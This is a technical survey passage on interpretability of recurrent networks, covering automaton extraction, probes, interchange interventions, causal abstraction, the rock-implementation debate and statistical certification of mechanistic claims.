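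In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu adapted quantized bottleneck insertion to extract controllers from recurrent neural networks trained on partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), planning problems in which the agent can't see the full state of its surroundings. Because each task has a known mathematical model, software can combine the model with the extracted controller and calculate the exact probability that the controller meets a requirement. If the probability is too low, the software identifies the situations responsible. Carr and colleagues then check how random the controller's choices are in those situations to decide whether to give it more memory states or retrain the network.

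In one small example, an agent has to reach a target with a probability of at least 0.9, but three of the states look the same to it. A controller that has one memory state and always goes up succeeds a third of the time. A controller with two memory states can go up first and then down, which meets the requirement.

*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to much larger problems. Its system, Lexpop, trains a recurrent policy, treats it as a black box and fits a finite-state controller to its recorded choices. One of the extraction methods lets the user set the number of memory states. On seven test problems, controllers with three memory states usually came close to the networks' performance. In a drone problem with 520,000 states, the network reached its goal with an estimated probability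 of 0.61, compared with an exactly calculated 0.58 for the controller and 0.40 for a leading planning program. The planner did better than both on a smaller rock-collecting problem.

The user can choose the number three, so it does not show how many states the network has, and sometimes it is clearly too small. Hudák and colleagues also looked for controllers that work across a family of related problems. In one of these families, the controllers fell further behind the network as it improved. The imitating network matched the original policy again when it was allowed a continuous memory, so the limit on memory had caused the loss.

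A machine can also become a working part of a new policy. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (Pan, Luo et al., 2026) uses an extension of L\* to learn a state machine from recordings of a robot at work. The machine tracks the phase of the task and outputs a rough movement, which a small network corrects. The machine is part of the new policy's mechanism because Pan and colleagues built the policy around it. It needn't describe how the robot's earlier policy worked, even if the recordings came from that policy.

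The most complete guarantees so far come from Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*. They trained small recurrent controllers to do arithmetic on a grid by reading, writing and moving one cell at a time. The training data included the actions of a hand-written program but not its internal states. Some controllers learned binary addition from 25 examples with numbers of at most three digits and could then add 5,000-digit numbers.

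Papazov and colleagues extracted finite controllers from the trained networks and proved that they add and multiply correctly for inputs of any length. Some of the controllers' tables also have missing entries, but the proofs show that no valid calculation needs them. A controller can have a different number of states from the hand-written program, because the proofs only require the two to take the same actions and stop at the same time.

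The proofs apply to the extracted controllers. To extend them to a network, Papazov and colleagues have to assume that its hidden states will always follow the extracted transitions, or stay within a fixed distance of the controller's states. They tested these assumptions on sample runs. In one case, the extracted graph stopped changing after 23 runs, which is good evidence, but not proof, that it is complete.

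## Testing whether the machine describes the mechanism

A test of mechanism is useful only if two networks with the same behavior could get different results on it. Some common tests don't meet this condition because every network that behaves like the extracted machine passes them, however it works inside.

To gather evidence beyond behavior, researchers can train a probe to find the machine's states in the activations, replace activations in an interchange intervention, and check predictions about damage, noise and hidden states that never occur in normal use. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) treats observing activations as a way to generate hypotheses and intervening on them as a way to test those hypotheses.

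### Finding the states with a probe

Every network with exactly the right behavior has a quotient map, and a flexible enough probe with enough data can usually learn that map, whatever the network's mechanism. We therefore learn little from the probe's success that we didn't already know from the network's behavior.

A successful linear probe is slightly more informative, because it shows that a weighted sum of activations separates the states. But for running parity, a linear output layer already guarantees this. The architecture can also separate the states without training, as in Kolen's untrained network. Running the same probe on an untrained network shows how much of the probe's accuracy does not depend on training.

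A network can also hold information it never uses. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts three conditions for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the thing. A probe tests only the first condition.

The third condition suggests that researchers can learn more from a probe by looking at the network's mistakes. Suppose a network reads bits and reports their parity only when it reaches a question mark. If a probe finds the wrong parity in the hidden state shortly before each wrong answer, and the right parity before each right one, the network probably bases its answers on the variable the probe found. This is still a correlation, so a researcher has to intervene to confirm it.

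### Swapping all of the state or only part of it

Replacing a recurrent network's whole hidden state with one from another run can't test its mechanism, because any network with the right behavior will then continue as that other run would have. For example, swapping all six hidden units in the parity networks studied by He and colleagues would have revealed nothing about how those networks work.

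Swapping part of the state can give different results in networks with the same behavior. For example, machine B, the four-state parity machine, stores the parity and the last symbol. An engineer could build it from two one-bit cells in at least two ways.

- The direct device keeps the parity in cell P and the last symbol in cell S. When it reads a 1, P flips. S always takes the value of the new symbol. The output is "odd" when P is 1.
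- The delayed device also keeps the last symbol in S, but its other cell, Q, holds the parity of the ones before that symbol. At each step, Q flips if S is 1, and then S takes the value of the new symbol. The output is "odd" when Q and S differ.

All cells start at 0. Both devices pass through the same four states with the same transitions and outputs, so they are isomorphic. Even a perfect extraction without minimization would give the same machine for both.

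If parity and the last symbol are separate variables, as in the direct device, changing the parity should reverse the current output and every later one. Changing the last symbol should affect no output, and the next symbol should overwrite the change. In the delayed device, changing S alone reverses the current output and every later one, because the device uses S to compute the parity.

The table shows the output immediately after a swap. The base prefix is always 10, which has odd parity. The donor prefix is either 11, which has even parity, or 01, which has odd parity.

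| Cells taken from the donor | Direct device, donor 11 | Delayed device, donor 11 | Direct device, donor 01 | Delayed device, donor 01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | odd | odd | odd | odd |
| Both | even | even | odd | odd |
| S only | odd | even | odd | even |
| P or Q only | even | odd | odd | even |

Only the third row distinguishes the two devices, since the first two rows are the same for both. The results with donor 01 show that parity in the delayed device depends on both cells. The recipient's prefix and the donor's both have odd parity, yet swapping either cell produces "even", which neither run would have given. An experimenter who used only donor 11 might wrongly conclude that the delayed device stores parity in S, because swapping S is enough to transfer that donor's parity.

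An experimenter can't confirm everything about machine B from outputs alone, because S doesn't affect them in the direct device. The experimenter can still check how the device updates S by changing S, letting the device read one more symbol, and then reading S with a probe. S should match the new symbol regardless of the change.

### Damage, noise and unfamiliar states

An extracted machine's table covers only states that some input can reach. The mechanism also determines what happens in other states, for example after damage.

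Cirillo and colleagues describe two common ways to disable a component. Zero ablation sets its activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. In the one-unit parity network, whose hidden state is 1 for even and −1 for odd, the two may be the same, because the average is zero when both states are equally common. The network multiplies its hidden state by 1 or −1 at every step, so once the state is zero, it stays zero and the network outputs "even" from then on. The two-state parity machine has no state corresponding to zero, so it can't be used to predict this behavior.

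Smaller disturbances can reveal how a network maintains its state. The device described earlier keeps three copies of the parity bit, flips all of them on a 1, and outputs the majority value. Another version first works out the majority, flips that value on a 1, and writes the result to all three cells. In normal use, both versions visit only 000 and 111, and both give correct answers after a fault in one cell. They give different answers if a fault flips the first cell in state 000, both versions read a 0, and another fault then flips the second cell. The first version ends in 110 and outputs "odd". The second version repaired the first fault when it read the 0, so it ends in 010 and correctly outputs "even".

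Trained networks can differ in a similar way. Chung and colleagues proved that affine networks can't correct drift between states, whereas tanh units can. A researcher could therefore disturb a hidden vector slightly and measure whether it returns toward its usual position over the next few symbols. The extracted machine may be the same whether or not the vector returns.

Unusual states also make experiments harder to interpret. Combining parts of two hidden vectors can produce a vector that the network would never reach in normal operation, and the network's response to it may involve connections it doesn't normally use. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, describe a dispute over whether some interventions mislead researchers by activating such dormant pathways. The two-cell devices avoid this problem because every combination of their cell values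 occurs in normal use. In a trained network, a researcher should check that the combined vectors resemble ordinary ones before relying on the result.

### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes a common language for these tests, so that interpretability research can avoid "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings. It compares a detailed causal model of the network with a simpler causal model of the algorithm.

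In the definitions that Geiger and colleagues give, a causal model is a set of variables together with a rule for computing each one from others. An intervention changes some of the rules, usually by fixing a variable at a chosen value. Let L be the detailed model and H the simpler one. A map τ translates the values of L's variables into values for H's variables, and a map ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an exact transformation of L if

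τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. "Run" stands for the values that all the variables take when the model runs. The equation means that a researcher can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm, and get the same answer either way.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement does not show where the network represents each variable of the algorithm. A constructive abstraction adds that information by assigning each of the algorithm's variables its own group of network variables, with no overlap between groups, and a function that computes the variable's value from its group.

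Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about two pairs of inputs. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. One algorithm first computes whether the first pair matches, then whether the second does, and finally compares the two results. In a small network built by hand for this task, two hidden units compare the first pair:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁).

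Both units are zero if the inputs are equal, and otherwise exactly one is positive. The algorithm's variable "the first pair matches" therefore corresponds to the two units together, not to either one alone, and it is true when h₁ = h₂.

For a minimal machine, the definition can be far too easy to satisfy. Suppose a researcher treats the whole hidden state at each step as one group. The quotient map q then gives the machine's state, and a whole-state swap that sets the network to a reachable hidden state h corresponds to setting the machine to q(h). All later states and outputs agree, because q respects transitions and outputs. The minimal machine is therefore a constructive abstraction of every recurrent network that has exactly the same behavior, including the roundabout parity device. The definition becomes demanding only when the proposed algorithm has several variables at each step and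 each needs its own part of the network.

A test that requires each variable to match its own group of neurons may be too demanding, because trained networks tend to spread each variable over many shared units. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier work on a network trained to compare pairs, where researchers could not match the algorithm to groups of neurons until they rotated the space of activations. Their method, distributed alignment search, learns the rotation by gradient descent so that swapping some of the rotated coordinates changes the output as the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues call the general approach abstraction under translation, in which a researcher redescribes the network with an invertible map and then groups the new variables.

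The delayed parity device illustrates a drawback of this flexibility. If P is 1 when Q and S differ and 0 otherwise, the pair (P, S) contains the same information as (Q, S), because each can be computed from the other. Described in terms of P and S, the delayed device is identical to the direct device, but changing S while keeping P fixed now means changing both physical cells at once. Researchers who permit this translation would say that the two devices implement the same two-variable algorithm, while those who consider only the original cells would disagree.

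Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar pair of circuits and acknowledge that many people would deny that one really implements the other's algorithm. But they keep the broad definition because an experimenter can still use it to work out exactly how to control the circuit. They require more of a good explanation, in particular that it help predict what the system will do with new inputs or after further training.

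### When almost any algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show how permissive this approach becomes when the translation can be any invertible map. They prove that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that solves it, under four further assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable.
- In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
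- From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons in the right order to accommodate the algorithm's variables.

The theorem covers interchange interventions, the tests researchers normally run. The second assumption, that each input produces its own vector of activations, explains much of the result. Those vectors then contain all the information about the input, and an invertible map can relabel them almost arbitrarily. Someone who knows the whole network can choose the labels so that each swap leads to a vector with the output the algorithm requires. Most of the algorithm's structure is then in the map rather than the network.

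When a recurrent network reaches the same hidden state after different inputs, fewer algorithms can be matched to it by relabeling its states. In the one-unit parity network, the hidden state is −1 after both 1 and 10, so no relabeling can recover the last symbol from it. The network therefore can't match an algorithm that needs to remember that symbol between steps. A transformer's cache usually retains the whole input, so it doesn't impose this limit.

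The experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained a small three-layer network to compare pairs of inputs and measured how often interchange interventions gave the output that an algorithm predicted. The score fell substantially in the third layer with linear maps but was close to perfect in all three layers with nonlinear maps. The nonlinear maps also scored above 80% on networks with random weights, which had not learned the task.

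The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and the task was to complete a sentence with the name that appears only once. A nonlinear map reached 100% on randomly initialized models. It also matched the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task. In the largest model, which began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map was almost perfect at every checkpoint. A linear map was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

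But these maps scored low on test sentences containing names that were absent from the maps' own training data. The maps had apparently learned something about particular names instead of a general way to find the variable. The theorem also guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. For an algorithm that copies the first input before comparing the pairs, the score stayed around 50% with every type of map that Sutter and colleagues tried. They attribute this to the limited capacity of their nonlinear map.

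Allowing only linear maps avoids the trivial matches but can miss real variables. In the circle network, which counts ones modulo 4 on a circle, no single direction carries the parity. Whichever direction a researcher swaps along, at least half of the swaps that should turn "even" into "odd" fail. Swapping along two independent directions always succeeds, but only because it replaces the whole state. A nonlinear map could isolate parity correctly, but the researcher would then have to show that the match isn't trivial. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy, and they note that the same debate about probes was never resolved. Testing on new inputs and untrained networks still provides useful checks.

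Even with strict rules, a network may have many perfect explanations. Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. They found 85 circuits within it that computed XOR perfectly on their own. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each of their neurons as logic gates.

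They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched them. They found 159 mappings that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm. When they repeated the experiment with networks of different sizes, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such mapping. The number of explanations fell when they trained a network to compute several logic functions at once, but the decrease stopped being statistically significant beyond four functions.

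These counts overstate the number of different mechanisms, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two explanations. Bayat Makou and colleagues found in Pythia models that circuits that look different can be largely interchangeable. But double counting can't fully explain the XOR result, because two different algorithms also passed the same test in the same network. Testing their predictions about damage or unusual activations might have distinguished them.

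Simplicity alone probably won't show whether the machine describes the network's mechanism. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should reject an entirely different explanation just because it needs one more node, and in their experiments sparsity did not single out one explanation. The same objection applies to choosing the minimal machine for its size.

### Putnam's rock and Chalmers's reply

Philosophers had already encountered this problem with physical systems. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton. Chalmers sets out the argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

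Putnam maps a rock's physical states over seven minutes onto an automaton that has no input and alternates between states A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because its surroundings constantly affect it. Putnam groups all its states from the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes and calls them A, then groups the rest and calls them B. Under this mapping, the rock passes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the automaton does.

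Chalmers objects that the mapping describes only one run. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to go from A to B reliably, even if its surroundings had been different. States and transitions that did not occur in this run would also need physical counterparts that behave correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock that warms in the morning sun. A mapping from its rising temperatures to an automaton's states fails the reliability requirement, because the same temperature in the evening may not be followed by a higher one.

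This reply rules out the ordinary rock but not every trivial implementation. Chalmers shows that a system with the right behavior implements every automaton with that behavior if it has two extra parts. One is an input memory, which enters a different state for every sequence of inputs. The other is a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it and provides counterparts for states that no input reaches from the start. With these additions, a device that always outputs zero would implement an automaton that checks whether numbers are prime and then outputs zero regardless of the result. The input memory plays much the same role as the second assumption in the theorem by Sutter and colleagues, and a transformer's cache is a real example of such a memory.

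Chalmers also points out that, by the minimization theorem, any two finite automata with the same behavior implement the same simpler automaton. The claim that a system implements its minimal machine is therefore true but adds nothing to a description of the system's behavior.

Chalmers solves this by requiring structured states. In his combinatorial state automaton, each state is a list of components, and each component must correspond to a separate physical region with the right causal connections to the others. The delayed parity device does not implement the direct device's two-component automaton, because it has no separate cell for the current parity. Many trained networks would also fail this test because their variables share neurons, so it is probably too strict for most work on neural networks.

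According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2024 proposal by Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini requires that the physical state reveal no more about the course of the computation than the computational state does. This seems to exclude an input memory, which reveals the entire history. It might also exclude networks with harmless redundant states, such as the halving network, whose activation shows how many symbols it has read.

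### The cost of certifying a claim

He et al. provide a theory of how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about a network's mechanism. The theory applies once a researcher has specified which part of the network corresponds to each variable and which interventions are possible.

θ denotes the mechanism, the rule that takes the system from one state to the next. A claim has the form F > c, where F is a number calculated from θ and c is a threshold. For example, F could be the success rate of an interchange intervention. The researcher chooses an error level α, the highest acceptable probability of asserting the claim when it is false. A certificate is a rule for deciding when the evidence is strong enough to assert the claim at that error level.

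The cost depends on a quantity called D\*:

D\*(θ) = max over w of the lowest value, over rivals θ′, of Σ w(a) · KL(P(θ, a) ‖ P(θ′, a)).

- θ′ is a rival mechanism that would make the claim false. The calculation also includes limits of such rivals.
- a is an experimental action, such as swapping one particular unit, and the sum runs over all available actions.
- w(a) is the share of trials that the researcher spends on action a.
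- P(θ, a) is the probability distribution of the results of action a under mechanism θ.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here it measures the average evidence per trial for θ over θ′, and it is zero if both predict the same distribution of results.

D\* is therefore the evidence per trial against the rival that is hardest to rule out, when the researcher divides the trials among the actions in the best possible way. He and colleagues prove that if D\* is zero, no certificate can assert the claim with a probability above α, however many trials the researcher runs. If D\* is positive, a certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs an average of at least

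log(1/α) / D\*

trials, where log is the natural logarithm.

The two parity devices make this concrete. Suppose a researcher wants to certify that a device is direct, the only rival is the delayed device, and the equipment misreads the output 10% of the time. If the researcher only observes behavior or swaps whole states, the devices predict the same results and D\* is zero. If the researcher instead reverses S and leaves the other cell alone, the recorded output changes 10% of the time in the direct device and 90% of the time in the delayed one. The divergence is

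0.9 · log(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76.

With α = 0.05, log(1/α) is about 3.0, so the researcher needs an average of at least 1.7 trials.

The number of trials needed rises quickly if a closer rival is possible. Suppose the claim is that reversing S affects fewer than 5% of outputs. In a rival at the 5% limit, the recorded output would change 14% of the time instead of 10%. D\* is then about 0.007, so certification takes at least 410 trials on average. The researcher can never certify that S has no effect, because rivals in which it has an arbitrarily small effect bring D\* down to zero.

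He and colleagues show the value of internal access with their four-unit recurrent network and the feed-forward chain that matches it at a delay of two steps. Observing inputs and outputs at that delay doesn't favor either system, so D\* is zero for the claim that distinguishes them. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the right system after about 17 trials on average, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four.

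They also tested the theory on seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Most of the claims were that some set of at most k attention heads is enough to carry the answer to a task. They certified 220 of 223 such claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. They had used pilot experiments to predict how many interventions each claim would need, and 89% of the actual counts fell within the predicted ranges.

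Estimates without such a guarantee can be unreliable. In GPT-2 models, He and colleagues simulated the common practice of testing every candidate set on the same 100 prompts and accepting the claim if any set scores above the threshold. When the best set's true score was half a percentage point below the threshold, this method accepted the claim 38% of the time.

A certificate establishes only the stated claim. If one set of two heads carries the answer, several other sets might do so too, and the heads could still be part of more than one algorithm. Ruling out alternatives takes much more work than finding one example. He and colleagues needed between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions per model to certify that no pair of heads was sufficient. Showing that a network stores parity in one place and nowhere else also takes more work, because the researcher has to test all the other places.
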